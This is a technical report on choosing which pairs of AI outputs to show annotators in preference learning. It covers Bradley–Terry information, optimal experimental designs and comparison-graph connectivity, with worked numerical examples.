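# Designing comparison queries for efficient and safe preference elicitation

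## What a comparison reveals about a preference

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them questions. In machine learning, the most common question is the comparison query, in which an annotator sees two outputs of an AI system, such as two replies to the same prompt, and says which is better. Developers use the answers to make language models more helpful and less harmful, and researchers have used them to teach simulated robots movements that are hard to specify in code. Statisticians worked with the same kind of data long before, in chess, wine tasting and psychology. They call a rule for choosing which pairs to show, and how often, a design.

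The choice matters because judging outputs costs far more than generating them. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the price of one human-labelled comparison at about $1.30, based on the crowdworker costs of an earlier project. They used a language model to write 214,528 conversations, each ending in two rival replies, for $15.56 in total. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a lower estimate for human labels of $0.10 to $0.70 a pair, with annotators spending between ten seconds and five minutes on each. A second language model can judge the replies instead for about a cent a pair, but judging still cost Banerjee and colleagues nearly seventy times as much as writing the conversations, partly because their judge voted 32 times on every pair.

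The number of pairs also grows faster than the number of outputs. A pool of n outputs contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so eight replies to one prompt form 28 pairs. Labelling them all at $1.30 each would cost $36.40, and a training set may hold tens of thousands of prompts.

### From answers to a policy

The standard way to use the answers is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, a network that predicts an output's reward, so that preferred outputs get higher numbers. They then adjust the policy, the system's probability distribution over outputs for each prompt, so that its outputs get high predicted reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had contractors compare video clips one or two seconds long, which took them three to five seconds per query. Between fifteen minutes and five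 hours of this feedback was enough for most of the simulated-robot and Atari tasks they tried.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to InstructGPT, a general-purpose language model, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their annotators ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt for some 33,000 prompts, and each ranking gave a comparison for every pair of outputs. These pairs overlap heavily, so the 28 pairs from a ranking of eight outputs are not 28 independent pieces of evidence. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, and they had to keep the pairs from each prompt together in training.

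Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, does without the separate reward model. RLHF usually maximises expected reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from a reference policy π₀, the model as it stood before this stage. The best policy under that objective has a known form:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

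Here x is the prompt, y the output, r the reward, and Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x). When an annotator compares two outputs for the same prompt, Z(x) cancels. The chance of each answer then depends only on probabilities computed from the policy, so developers can train the policy on the answers as they would a classifier. DPO in its original form uses a fixed dataset of comparisons, so someone must still choose the pairs beforehand.

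### The Bradley–Terry model

Both methods need a rule that connects rewards with answers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), with d = r(A) − r(B).

The difference d is the reward gap. When the gap is 0, the two outputs are equally likely to be chosen, and when it is 2, the better output has an 88 per cent chance. Ernst Zermelo devised the model in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth's *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). Of the many justifications they collect, perhaps the simplest is that odds should multiply. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1. The Bradley–Terry model follows if this rule holds for all items.

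Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model. If A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no set of rewards can reproduce the pattern, a limitation that Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. But the model reduces how much we have to learn from comparisons. Eight outputs have 28 pairwise probabilities, and under the model seven numbers determine all of them. So we don't need to ask all 28 questions, and should choose carefully which ones to ask.

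The usual fitting method is maximum likelihood, which picks the rewards that make the observed answers most probable. For a single pair, if 73 of 100 answers favour A, the estimated reward gap is log(73/27), or about 0.99. If the answers are unanimous, the estimate is infinite. Ford proved in 1957 that a unique finite fit exists exactly when, for every split of the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. A penalty on large rewards keeps the estimates finite even when this condition fails.

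Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that if the Bradley–Terry model is false, training still approaches the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, where closeness weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data. The choice of pairs therefore influences which rewards the training approaches, as well as the precision of the estimate.

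The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of every output for a prompt doesn't change any predicted answer. Rafailov and colleagues show that such shifts also leave the optimal policy unchanged, even when they vary from prompt to prompt. Developers therefore set the reward level by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, gave human-written demonstrations an average reward of zero. But no convention determines which outputs are acceptable.

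### The information in one answer

How much does one answer narrow the estimate of a gap? Write y = 1 if A wins and y = 0 if B wins. The log-likelihood of the answer is y log p + (1−y) log(1−p). The slope of the logistic function is p(1−p), so differentiating with respect to d once gives y − p, and differentiating again gives −p(1−p). Fisher information, the standard measure of how much an observation should tell about an unknown quantity, is the expected value of that second derivative with its sign reversed:

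I(d) = p(1−p)

After n independent answers about one pair, the variance of the estimated gap is roughly 1/(n·p(1−p)).

| Reward gap | Chance that the better output wins | Information p(1−p) | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 127 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 238 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 1,415 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 10,136 |

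One answer about an evenly matched pair gives about as much information as a hundred answers about a pair six units apart. The chance that all of a hundred annotators pick the better output is 78 per cent with a gap of 6 and 97 per cent with a gap of 8. Unanimous agreement among a hundred annotators is therefore very weak evidence about which of the two gaps is correct.

Even matches are not always the best questions to ask, because the value of an answer also depends on what is already known. Stanford's lecture course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* accounts for this in its formula for the value of the next answer. For a single pair, the formula reduces to log(1 + p(1−p)·v), where v is the current variance of the estimated gap. If v is 4, an even match scores 0.69. After a thousand answers, v has fallen to about 0.004 and the same question scores 0.001, although its outcome is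 just as unpredictable. When answers bear on many rewards at once, an information matrix replaces the single number. The calculation also assumes that annotators err only as the logistic curve predicts, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found systematic inconsistency in two preference datasets.

### Three aims that call for different pairs

People who collect comparisons may want accurate reward gaps, a correct ranking of outputs, or a policy that behaves well. A perfect reward model would provide all three, but a limited budget will not, so the best pairs to compare depend on the aim. Suppose four replies A, B, C and D have true rewards of 3.0, 2.8, −1.0 and −1.2.

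For estimating gaps, the efficient questions compare A with B and C with D, and each answer gives almost 0.25 units of information. But however many of these questions are asked, they can't show how far the two good replies stand above the two bad ones. Some questions therefore have to compare a good reply with a bad one, even though each answer gives only around 0.018 units.

If only the order matters, one answer is nearly enough for a distant pair, since it is right about 98 per cent of the time. Close pairs need far more. When annotators prefer B to A in 45 per cent of cases, it takes roughly 270 answers before a majority vote has a 95 per cent chance of favouring A. The evenly matched pairs that are best for measuring a gap are therefore the worst for learning which item is preferred. Pukdee and colleagues use the condition that a reward model orders a pair correctly whenever its error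 about the gap is smaller than the gap. In their simulations, rewards spread further apart in the same order were easier to rank, especially when comparisons were few.

Ranking accuracy also depends on the outputs being ranked. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of several datasets and tested them on general instruction-following. Two models trained on datasets that emphasise safety ordered 74 and 75 per cent of the test pairs correctly, compared with 82 per cent for a model trained on the same kind of pairs as the test.

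Swapping the order of A and B would hardly make the policy worse for users. With β = 1 and a reference policy that produces the four replies equally often, the optimal policy produces A 54 per cent of the time, B 44 per cent, and C and D less than 1 per cent each. But if the reward model mistakenly scores D at 3.0, the policy will produce D 35 per cent of the time. *Action*, a Stanford textbook chapter, draws a related distinction between measuring preferences, which aims to reduce uncertainty, and acting on them, which aims to choose well while uncertainty remains.

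### Fixed, batch and adaptive designs

How informative a pair is depends on the rewards that the comparisons are meant to uncover, so it also matters when the designer chooses the pairs. In a fixed design, the designer chooses every pair before anyone answers. In an adaptive design, the designer uses earlier answers to choose later pairs, and may go as far as refitting the reward model after every answer. A batch design falls between the two. Annotators label many pairs in parallel, and the design becomes adaptive if the designer refits the model before choosing the next batch. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe methods that choose a whole batch for its combined information and others that score every available pair under the current model and ask about the highest-scoring one. Some methods also choose which annotator to ask.

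In practice, collecting comparisons in batches suits the pace of labelling better than retraining after each one. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, so retraining a large network after each would have meant thousands of training runs. Ouyang and colleagues describe a slower cycle, in which developers collect new comparisons on the current best policy and then train a new reward model and a new policy. Most of their data, however, came from policies that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

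Choosing queries adaptively does not guarantee better results. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and queried the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They called this a crude approximation to the value of a query and found that it worsened performance in some tasks.

### Rare and dangerous outputs

These aims are harder to meet when safety is at stake. A reply that helps someone build a weapon could do far more harm than a slightly dull one, but a reasonably well-trained system seldom gives that kind of help. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators flag violent content, harmful advice and other faults, but most of these appeared too rarely to show significant differences between models.

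If one output in 10,000 is dangerous, eight outputs for each of 33,000 prompts would include about 26 dangerous ones. Annotators who labelled one random pair per prompt would see six or seven of them.

Choosing pairs by p(1−p) may miss dangerous errors in the reward model. If the model correctly scores a dangerous output six units below an ordinary one, the rule gives the pair low priority, which is reasonable because the answer would change little. But if the model wrongly scores the dangerous output six units above the ordinary one, the predicted gap is just as wide, so the pair gets the same low priority. Policy training then makes the dangerous output more likely. With β = 1, every six units of overestimated reward multiply its odds relative to a correctly scored reply by about 400.

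## Optimal designs for a fixed set of items

In the earlier example of four replies, a designer who scored pairs one at a time by p(1−p) would never compare a good reply with a bad one. Statisticians avoid this problem by scoring a whole design at once. Their theory is simplest when the items are few and fixed, such as a handful of replies to one prompt, and annotators can compare any two as often as the designer likes.

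### Building the information matrix

Suppose n items have unknown rewards. For items i and j, let x_ij be a column of n numbers with 1 in place i, −1 in place j and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying each number by the corresponding item's reward and adding the results gives the reward gap, r_i − r_j. One answer provides p_ij(1−p_ij) units of information about that gap. Its information about all the rewards together is the n-by-n matrix p_ij(1−p_ij) x_ij x_ijᵀ, where ᵀ turns the column into a row. If the items are A, B and C, then x_AB x_ABᵀ has the rows (1, −1, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), so an answer about A and B gives no direct information about C.

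A design gives each pair a share w_ij of the comparisons, and the shares add up to one. Independent answers add their information, so the average information per comparison is

M = Σ w_ij p_ij(1−p_ij) x_ij x_ijᵀ

with the sum running over all pairs. After N comparisons the total is N·M, and its inverse approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated rewards. As it stands M has no inverse, because adding a constant to every reward changes no answer. The usual repair is to fix one reward at zero and delete its row and column, which leaves n−1 unknowns.

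For three items with C fixed at zero, write u_AB for w_AB·p_AB(1−p_AB), and likewise for the other pairs. The two remaining rows are (u_AB + u_AC, −u_AB) and (−u_AB, u_AB + u_BC), and the determinant is

det M = u_AB·u_BC + u_AB·u_AC + u_AC·u_BC

Each term contains two pairs that together connect all three items. A design that uses only one pair has a determinant of zero, so it cannot place the third item relative to the other two, no matter how many answers are collected.

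The variance of the estimated gap between items i and j is x_ijᵀM⁻¹x_ij divided by N. It depends on both direct comparisons of i with j and indirect comparisons through other items, which combine like resistances in an electrical circuit.

### Four criteria

Using a comparison on one pair leaves fewer for the others, so no design minimises every variance at once. The designer has to reduce M to a single number and optimise that.

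D-optimality maximises the determinant of M. This minimises the volume of the ellipsoid of rewards that fit the answers about equally well, and so limits overall uncertainty about the rewards. A-optimality minimises the average variance of the estimates. E-optimality minimises the largest variance of any unit-length combination of rewards, which helps avoid measuring one direction badly. Suppose one design leaves variances of 1 and 9 in two independent directions, and another leaves 3 and 3. The two are equally good under D-optimality because their ellipsoids have equal volume. The second is better under A-optimality, with an average variance of 3 rather than 5, and under E-optimality, with a maximum of 3 rather than 9.

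D-optimality is the most common choice, partly because the D-optimal design doesn't depend on which reward the designer fixes at zero, whereas the A-optimal design can. But D-optimality can be a worse choice when the individual estimates matter. Yang, Chen and Yang (2025), in *A-optimal Designs under Generalized Linear Models*, simulated a potato-packing experiment with yes-or-no outcomes, and their A-optimal design estimated the coefficients with a smaller average error than a D-optimal one at every sample size they tried.

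G-optimality is about predictions. It minimises the largest value, over all pairs, of the score

s_ij = p_ij(1−p_ij) · x_ijᵀM⁻¹x_ij

Dividing this by N gives the variance of the predicted win probability relative to the noise in a single answer. The criterion protects against the fitted rewards predicting any pair's outcome badly. It protects much less against errors in the size of very large reward gaps, since mistaking a gap of 8 for a gap of 6 hardly changes the prediction.

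### Three items with different rewards

If A, B and C have equal rewards, every answer carries 0.25 units of information and the D-optimal design gives each pair a third of the comparisons. If the rewards are instead 0, 2 and 4, an answer about A and B, or about B and C, carries 0.105 units, and an answer about A and C carries 0.0177. The D-optimal design then splits the comparisons equally between the first two pairs and never compares A with C.

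The determinant for this design is 0.105²/4, or 0.00276. For the even design it is (0.105² + 2 × 0.105 × 0.0177)/9, or 0.00164. Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe (2022), in *Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Models via Graph Laplacians*, compare designs by D-efficiency, the ratio of a design's determinant to the best design's, raised to the power 1/(n−1). A design with an efficiency of one half needs twice as many comparisons as the best one. Here the ratio is 0.594 and its square root is 0.77, so the even design needs about 1.3 times as many.

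Comparing A and C only through B is more efficient than comparing them directly, even when the goal is to estimate the distance between them. Estimating that gap of 4 to a standard error of 0.2 takes 1,415 direct comparisons, but about 950 if half compare A with B and half compare B with C. A direct comparison is less informative because its answer is almost certain beforehand.

The extreme pair's share of the comparisons shrinks gradually as the gaps between rewards grow. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the extreme pair gets 6 per cent of the comparisons and each neighbouring pair gets 47 per cent. When the items are equally spaced, the extreme pair's share reaches zero once the gap between neighbours is about 1.06, where the better neighbour wins 74 per cent of the time.

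### Checking a design

In 1960 Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved an equivalence theorem that lets a designer check whether any other split does better. Under the theorem, D-optimality and G-optimality select the same designs, and a design is optimal exactly when no pair scores above the number of unknowns, here n−1. Lee and Oh (2026), in *Optimal Design for Multinomial Logit Model with Applications to Best Assortment Identification*, prove a version for queries that ask for the best of several items. The Bradley–Terry model is the case of two items.

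This holds because the logarithm of the determinant, as a function of the shares, has a single peak. Moving a little of the budget towards a pair changes the logarithm at the rate s_ij − (n−1), so if no pair scores above n−1, no such move can increase it and the design is already at the peak. The theorem treats the shares as continuous, but a real design has to round them to whole numbers of comparisons.

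In the example with rewards 0, 2 and 4, the limit is 2. Under the design that omits the extreme pair, A–B and B–C both score exactly 2 and A–C scores 0.67, so the design passes. Under the even design, the neighbouring pairs score 2.62 and the extreme pair scores 0.76, so the design fails. The scores also show that moving comparisons from A–C to the neighbouring pairs would improve it. Repeating such moves is a standard way to compute optimal designs, and Lee and Oh use it with a stopping rule based on the highest score.

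If a design fails the test, its D-efficiency is still at least n−1 divided by its highest score. This bound can be calculated without finding the optimal design. For the even design, the bound is 2/2.62, or 0.76, close to the true 0.77.

### Optimal for which rewards?

All of these calculations took the rewards as known. In ordinary linear regression, M depends only on the settings the experimenter chooses, so one can work out the best design in advance. In the Bradley–Terry model M also depends on the unknown rewards, through p_ij(1−p_ij). Statisticians therefore call a design locally optimal, meaning optimal for one assumed set of rewards. A wrong assumption can cost a good deal:

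| Shares for A–B, B–C and A–C | D-efficiency if the rewards are equal | D-efficiency if they are 0, 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 50%, 0%, 50% | 0.87 | 0.41 |

In the last row, the designer correctly expects widely spaced rewards but puts the wrong item in the middle. This design needs 2.4 times as many comparisons as the best one, which is much worse than spreading the comparisons evenly.

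Graßhoff and Schwabe (2008) were the first to study the three-item case, in *Optimal design for the Bradley–Terry paired comparison model*. They completely described the optimal designs in simple examples and found that the structure of the design, including which pairs it uses, changes substantially with the rewards.

### Designs with few pairs

A design needs at least n−1 pairs to place n items on one scale, and it is saturated if it uses exactly that many. Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019) prove in *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* that every saturated D-optimal design is a path, meaning a chain in which each item is compared with at most two others. Comparing every reply with one fixed reference reply is convenient, but it is therefore never D-optimal for four or more items.

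Suppose a design compares A with both B and C, and B's reward lies between those of A and C. Replacing A–C with B–C keeps all the items connected and narrows the reward gap, so each answer is more informative and the determinant rises. Repeating the swap produces a chain that links the items in order of reward. The determinant for this chain is a product of n−1 terms, one for each adjacent pair, and it is largest when each pair gets an equal share of the comparisons.

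For replies A, B, C and D, with rewards 3.0, 2.8, −1.0 and −1.2, the D-optimal design is the chain A–B, B–C, C–D, with a third of the comparisons on each pair. This is optimal by the equivalence theorem, since the three omitted pairs all score below 3. B–C gets as many comparisons as each of the other two pairs, even though a B–C answer carries less than a tenth as much information as an answer about either of them. With 300 comparisons, the standard error is 0.20 for the A–B gap and 0.68 for the B–C gap.

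Someone who cares mainly about the distance between good and bad replies may find that a poor trade-off. If the designer keeps the same chain but minimises the average variance of its three gaps, the shares should be proportional to 1/√(p(1−p)), by a formula of Yang and colleagues. B–C then receives 63 per cent of the comparisons, its standard error falls to 0.50, and the standard errors of the two close pairs rise to 0.27. The better split depends on what the rewards are for.

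Saturated designs have weaknesses that the efficiency figures don't reflect. Choosing the right chain requires already knowing the order of the items, and four items have 12 possible chains. A chain also can't be used to test the Bradley–Terry model, since a design that never compares A with C can't reveal a cycle of preferences. Finally, the approximation behind M needs many answers. With ten comparisons on each of two pairs whose gap is 2, there is a 48 per cent chance that all ten answers agree for at least one pair, which makes the maximum-likelihood estimate infinite.

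For four items, Kahle and colleagues derive polynomial inequalities that define the set of possible rewards for which a given design is optimal. The main problem in computing these inequalities is the complexity of the computer algebra, according to the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences' *Research Briefs*. Röttger and colleagues later rewrote the task so that existing algorithms could solve it numerically, and found exact formulas for some five-item designs that had been too difficult to derive. Based on simulations, they conjecture that even designs with more pairs than a chain have a simple structure, in which any loop of four or more items has a shortcut across it.

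### Designing without knowing the rewards

The simplest remedy is to design as if all rewards were equal. Every p(1−p) is then 0.25, and the even design is D-optimal. How much efficiency this loses depends on how far apart the rewards really are. A pair's share of the comparisons multiplied by its score can't exceed 1, so under the even design no score is above n(n−1)/2, and its efficiency is at least 2/n. Efficiency approaches that limit when all the gaps are wide, because only the n−1 neighbouring pairs then carry much information. With three items, the even design therefore needs at most 1.5 times as many comparisons as the best design, and with eight items at most four times as many.

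Röttger and colleagues measured the loss for six items and queries that ask for the best of three. They drew the rewards from a normal distribution a thousand times for each of several standard deviations. The even design's average efficiency was 0.99 at a standard deviation of 0.5, 0.89 at 1, and 0.54 at 2. As the standard deviation increased, the optimal design went from using nearly all 20 possible sets of three to using about six.

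Many real sets of items are close enough for indifference to be a reasonable assumption. Röttger and colleagues analysed 633 matches between the 13 teams in cricket's Indian Premier League. By their figures, the strongest team would beat the weakest about 80 per cent of the time. An even schedule would have had an efficiency of 0.988, while the actual schedule, which wasn't designed to measure the teams' strength, had an efficiency of 0.775. Replies sampled from one language model for one prompt may be similarly close, but a set that includes a dangerous or nonsensical reply probably isn't.

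A second remedy is to put a prior probability distribution on the rewards and choose the design that does best on average over it. Glickman and Jensen complain in *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design* that typical paired-comparison designs make it difficult to use prior information, and that methods which do use it are often ad hoc. Suppose a designer considers two cases equally likely: the three rewards are equal, or they are 0, 2 and 4. Maximising the average logarithm of the determinant gives about 46.5 per cent of the comparisons to each neighbouring pair and 7 per cent to the extreme pair. This design has an efficiency of 0.92 if the rewards are equal and 0.95 if they are 0, 2 and 4.

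But the compromise works only because the designer knows that B would be in the middle. If the prior allows for widely spaced rewards but contains no information about their order, the three pairs are interchangeable, and the best design on average is again an even split among them. So a prior saves comparisons only if it distinguishes between pairs. For AI outputs, an earlier reward model's predictions could do that, though any errors in them would carry over into the design.

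A more cautious designer can guard against the worst case. Graßhoff and Schwabe's preprint, *Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Paired Comparison Model*, proposes maximin efficient designs, which maximize the lowest efficiency over all possible rewards, and reports that they perform well for all parameter settings. When nothing is known about the items, the even design is the maximin one, by the same symmetry argument. Its guaranteed efficiency is 2/n, which is respectable for three items but weak for eight. Maximin designs sacrifice performance on likely rewards to protect against extreme ones.

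The remaining option is to proceed in stages. The designer spreads a first batch of comparisons evenly, estimates the rewards, and computes the optimal design for those estimates. Lee and Oh's algorithm starts with an exploration phase for this purpose, and Yang and colleagues suggest taking the assumed values from a pilot or an earlier study. The loss can be very small, because the pilot answers still count toward the final estimates. Suppose the true rewards are 0, 2 and 4 and the designer has 300 comparisons. Spreading them all evenly is as informative as 231 optimally placed comparisons. If the designer spreads only the first 30 evenly and divides the rest between the two neighbouring pairs, the equivalent number rises to 293.

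This assumes that the pilot identifies the neighbours, which is likely when the gaps are this wide. With ten comparisons of two items whose gap is 2, the chance of a tie or a majority for the wrong item is under half a per cent. The pilot is much less reliable for nearly equal items, but mistaking their order matters less because the efficient designs for either order are close to the even one. Using a pilot also means waiting between batches and refitting the model. If the pilot returns unanimous answers, the designer also needs to penalise large rewards, or the second stage will drop a pair that it should keep.

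### Items described by attributes

So far each item has had its own reward, unrelated to the others. Researchers in marketing and psychology more often describe items by attributes and ask how much each attribute matters. *On the Design of Paired Comparison Experiments with Application* (2019) gives the example of a 1976 study of coffee preferences by Bradley and El-Helbawy, who considered the effect of each attribute and the interactions between two or three of them. Attributes interact when the effect of one depends on another. For example, annotators might like long replies that contain examples but dislike long replies that don't.

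Each item now has a list of features, f, with an entry for every effect and interaction. The information matrix keeps its form, with x_ij replaced by f(i) − f(j). The unknowns are the effects, and there are usually far fewer of them than items. For example, suppose replies vary in four ways (long or short, formal or informal, with or without an example, with or without a caveat). There are 16 kinds of reply and 120 pairs, but only four main effects and six two-way interactions to estimate.

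Nyarko and Schwabe (2018), in *Optimal Designs for Second-Order Interactions in Paired Comparison Experiments with Binary Attributes*, work out which pairs are most informative, assuming the respondent is indifferent between the two items. The best pairs for estimating main effects differ in every attribute. These pairs give no information about two-way interactions, because if attributes are coded +1 and −1, an interaction is the product of two codes, and reversing both leaves the product unchanged. The best pairs for estimating two-way interactions differ in about half of the attributes. No design is best for both, so Nyarko and Schwabe use the D-criterion to balance them.

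Their formulas give the following figures for four attributes. The last column shows each pair's score under a design that contains one copy of each pair that differs in two or three attributes.

| Attributes that differ | Information on each main effect | Information on each two-way interaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.67 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 6.7 |

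There are ten unknowns and no score exceeds 10, so by the equivalence theorem this design of 80 pairs is D-optimal for estimating the main effects and two-way interactions together.

Assuming indifference is awkward, since the experiment would be pointless if no attribute mattered. If each of the four attributes changes the reward by 1, a reply with the better version of all four is 4 units above a reply with none, and comparing them gives 0.018 units of information instead of the assumed 0.25. But the assumption makes the mathematics much easier by reducing the problem to one about a linear model. Großmann, Holling and colleagues found in *A Comparison of Efficient Designs for Choices Between Two Options* that, under this assumption, designs derived for the linear model are also optimal for choices, and often need considerably fewer choice sets when main effects are of primary interest.

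Items that differ in many ways are also hard to judge. In *Optimal 2^K Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions*, Nyarko (2019) warns that this difficulty makes the estimates less valid, and derives designs that vary only some attributes in each comparison. Exactly optimal designs can require many comparisons. A companion paper, Nyarko's *Optimal designs for third-order interactions in paired comparison experiments* (2019), presents its designs as benchmarks for smaller ones and as starting points for building them. A catalogue from the University of Magdeburg lists optimal designs for four to six attributes in which each pair differs in two or three. To remain practical, it includes only designs with at most 100 comparisons.

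Attributes also affect which pairs are worth comparing. Two identical replies are perfectly balanced, but comparing them gives no information about any attribute's effect. If there is a single attribute that can take any value, the information about its effect is p(1−p) times the squared difference between the two items on that attribute. This is greatest when the reward gap is about 2.4 and the better item wins 92 per cent of the time. With several attributes, the designer can let one offset another, so that the items differ widely but have similar rewards. Schwabe, Graßhoff and colleagues construct optimal designs of this kind in *Utility Balance and Design Optimality in Logistic Models* for when one attribute is an unrestricted number, and these designs come close to balancing the two options.

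Describing items by features can greatly reduce the number of pairs a design needs. Lee and Oh prove that, for d unknown effects, some optimal design uses at most d(d+1)/2 different pairs. For n unrelated items, d is n−1 and the bound equals the total number of pairs. For 100 replies described by five features, the bound is 15 of the 4,950 pairs. Lee and Oh note that the features can come from a neural network, but the bound holds only if the reward is a weighted sum of them. A reward model that is still learning its features doesn't meet that condition.

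## How the network of comparisons limits accuracy

When each item has a separate reward, we can learn how two items differ only by comparing them directly or through other items. The chosen pairs form a network whose shape limits accuracy, and extra labels on the wrong pairs can't remove that limit.

### The comparison graph and its Laplacian

Draw a point for each item and a line between any two items that annotators compare. This is the comparison graph. Its Laplacian, L, holds the same information as a matrix. Each diagonal entry is the number of comparisons that involve an item, and the entry for items i and j is minus the number of comparisons between them, m_ij. If annotators compare A with B 30 times and B with C 10 times, the rows are (30, −30, 0), (−30, 40, −10) and (0, −10, 10). For any list v with one number per item,

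vᵀLv = Σ m_ij (v_i − v_j)²

with the sum running over all pairs. Weighting each comparison by p(1−p) turns L into the total information matrix. For nearly equal items every weight is about a quarter, so the total information is L/4.

Suppose the graph has two parts with no comparisons between them. Let v be 1 for every item in one part and 0 for every item in the other. Every term in the sum is then zero, so raising all the rewards in one part by the same amount changes no predicted answer. More labels within the parts would not show how much higher the rewards in one part are than those in the other.

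Fitting software may return rewards even when no comparisons connect two groups of replies. Suppose annotators compare the four replies from earlier, with true rewards of 3.0, 2.8, −1.0 and −1.2, but only A with B and C with D. A small penalty on squared rewards makes each pair average zero. With plenty of data, A and C both get a reward of about 0.1, so a bad reply is rated as highly as the best one.

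*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines this risk for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of them. Once the operators retire a model, users can't compare it with models added later. In a simulation of 2,000 contests among seven models of known strength, a dense comparison graph gave the correct ranking, but a graph with restricted pairings put four of the seven in the wrong place. The simulation doesn't establish that the Arena's real graph has become disconnected.

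Preference data for language models are usually disconnected by design, because annotators compare replies to the same prompt and no comparisons link different prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that the answers therefore leave each prompt's reward level undetermined. This doesn't affect the optimal policy, but it would matter to a developer who blocked every output below one fixed reward, since the same reward could mean different things for different prompts.

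### Comparisons as wires

Even when the comparison graph is connected, some reward gaps can be estimated poorly. These gaps can be identified by treating the graph as an electrical circuit in which each comparison is a wire with conductance p(1−p), where p is the probability that one item is preferred to the other. An evenly matched comparison then has a resistance of 4. The variance of the estimated reward gap between two items is approximately their effective resistance, which is the resistance a meter would measure between them in the whole circuit.

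The two agree because variances and resistances combine by the same rules. If annotators compare A with B and B with C, the estimated gap between A and C is the sum of two independent estimates, and their variances add like resistances in series. If two separate routes connect A to C, the best estimate weights each route by its precision, the reciprocal of its variance, and the precisions add like conductances in parallel. Chen (2023), in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*, notes that effective resistance equals the Cramér–Rao bound, the lowest variance an unbiased estimator can have. With enough answers, maximum likelihood comes close to this bound.

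Adding a wire to a circuit never raises the resistance between any two points, so, at least in this approximation, an extra comparison never makes an estimated gap less precise. But when the number of comparisons is fixed, precision depends on which items are compared with each other.

### Ten items and 900 comparisons

Suppose ten items have nearly equal rewards and the designer can collect 900 comparisons. A complete graph compares every pair, a star compares one central item with each of the others, and a chain compares each item with the next. A ring is a chain that also compares the last item with the first.

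| Design | Comparisons per pair used | Variance between compared items | Largest variance | Average variance over all 45 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 20 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Star | 100 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Ring | 90 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Chain | 100 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.15 |

In the star and the chain, each link has 100 comparisons, which give it a conductance of 25 and a variance of 0.04. Two outer items of the star are two links apart, so the variance of their estimated difference is 0.08. The ends of the chain are nine links apart, so the variance there is 0.36, or a standard error of 0.6. In the complete graph, the 20 direct comparisons of two items have a conductance of only 5, but eight routes through the other items add 2.5 each, which brings the total to 25, the same as for one link in the star or chain.

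The middle column is the same for every design because, for n nearly equal items and N comparisons, the average variance over the comparisons actually made is 4(n−1)/N for any connected graph. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove more generally that when each pair is weighted by how often the design uses it, the best achievable error doesn't depend on the graph's shape, up to constant factors. A developer who tests a reward model on more pairs of the kind used in training could therefore fail to notice that the design is badly connected.

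The complete graph does better here because the items are close. If the items are two units apart and the chain links them in the right order, the variance of the estimated difference between the two end items is 0.86 for the chain and more than 2.3 for the complete graph. This agrees with the D-optimal designs for widely spaced items, which were chains.

### Bounds for any network

Shah and colleagues ask how large the total squared error of all the rewards can be in the worst case. Their answer depends on λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian after dividing it by N. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero, because adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. λ₂ measures how well the design covers the contrast between items that it covers worst, and it is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected. In this report's notation, their bounds include

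c₁·n²/N ≤ worst-case expected error ≤ c₂·n/(λ₂N)

where the lower bound applies to every method of estimation and the upper bound to maximum likelihood.

For the complete graph λ₂ is 2/(n−1) and for the star it is 1/(n−1), so the upper bound for both also grows as n²/N. Both designs are therefore as good as possible up to a constant factor. For a chain, λ₂ shrinks as 1/n³, and Shah and colleagues show that the error grows at least as fast as n³/N. With ten times as many items, keeping the same total error takes about 100 times as many comparisons for a complete graph or a star, but at least 1,000 times as many for a chain.

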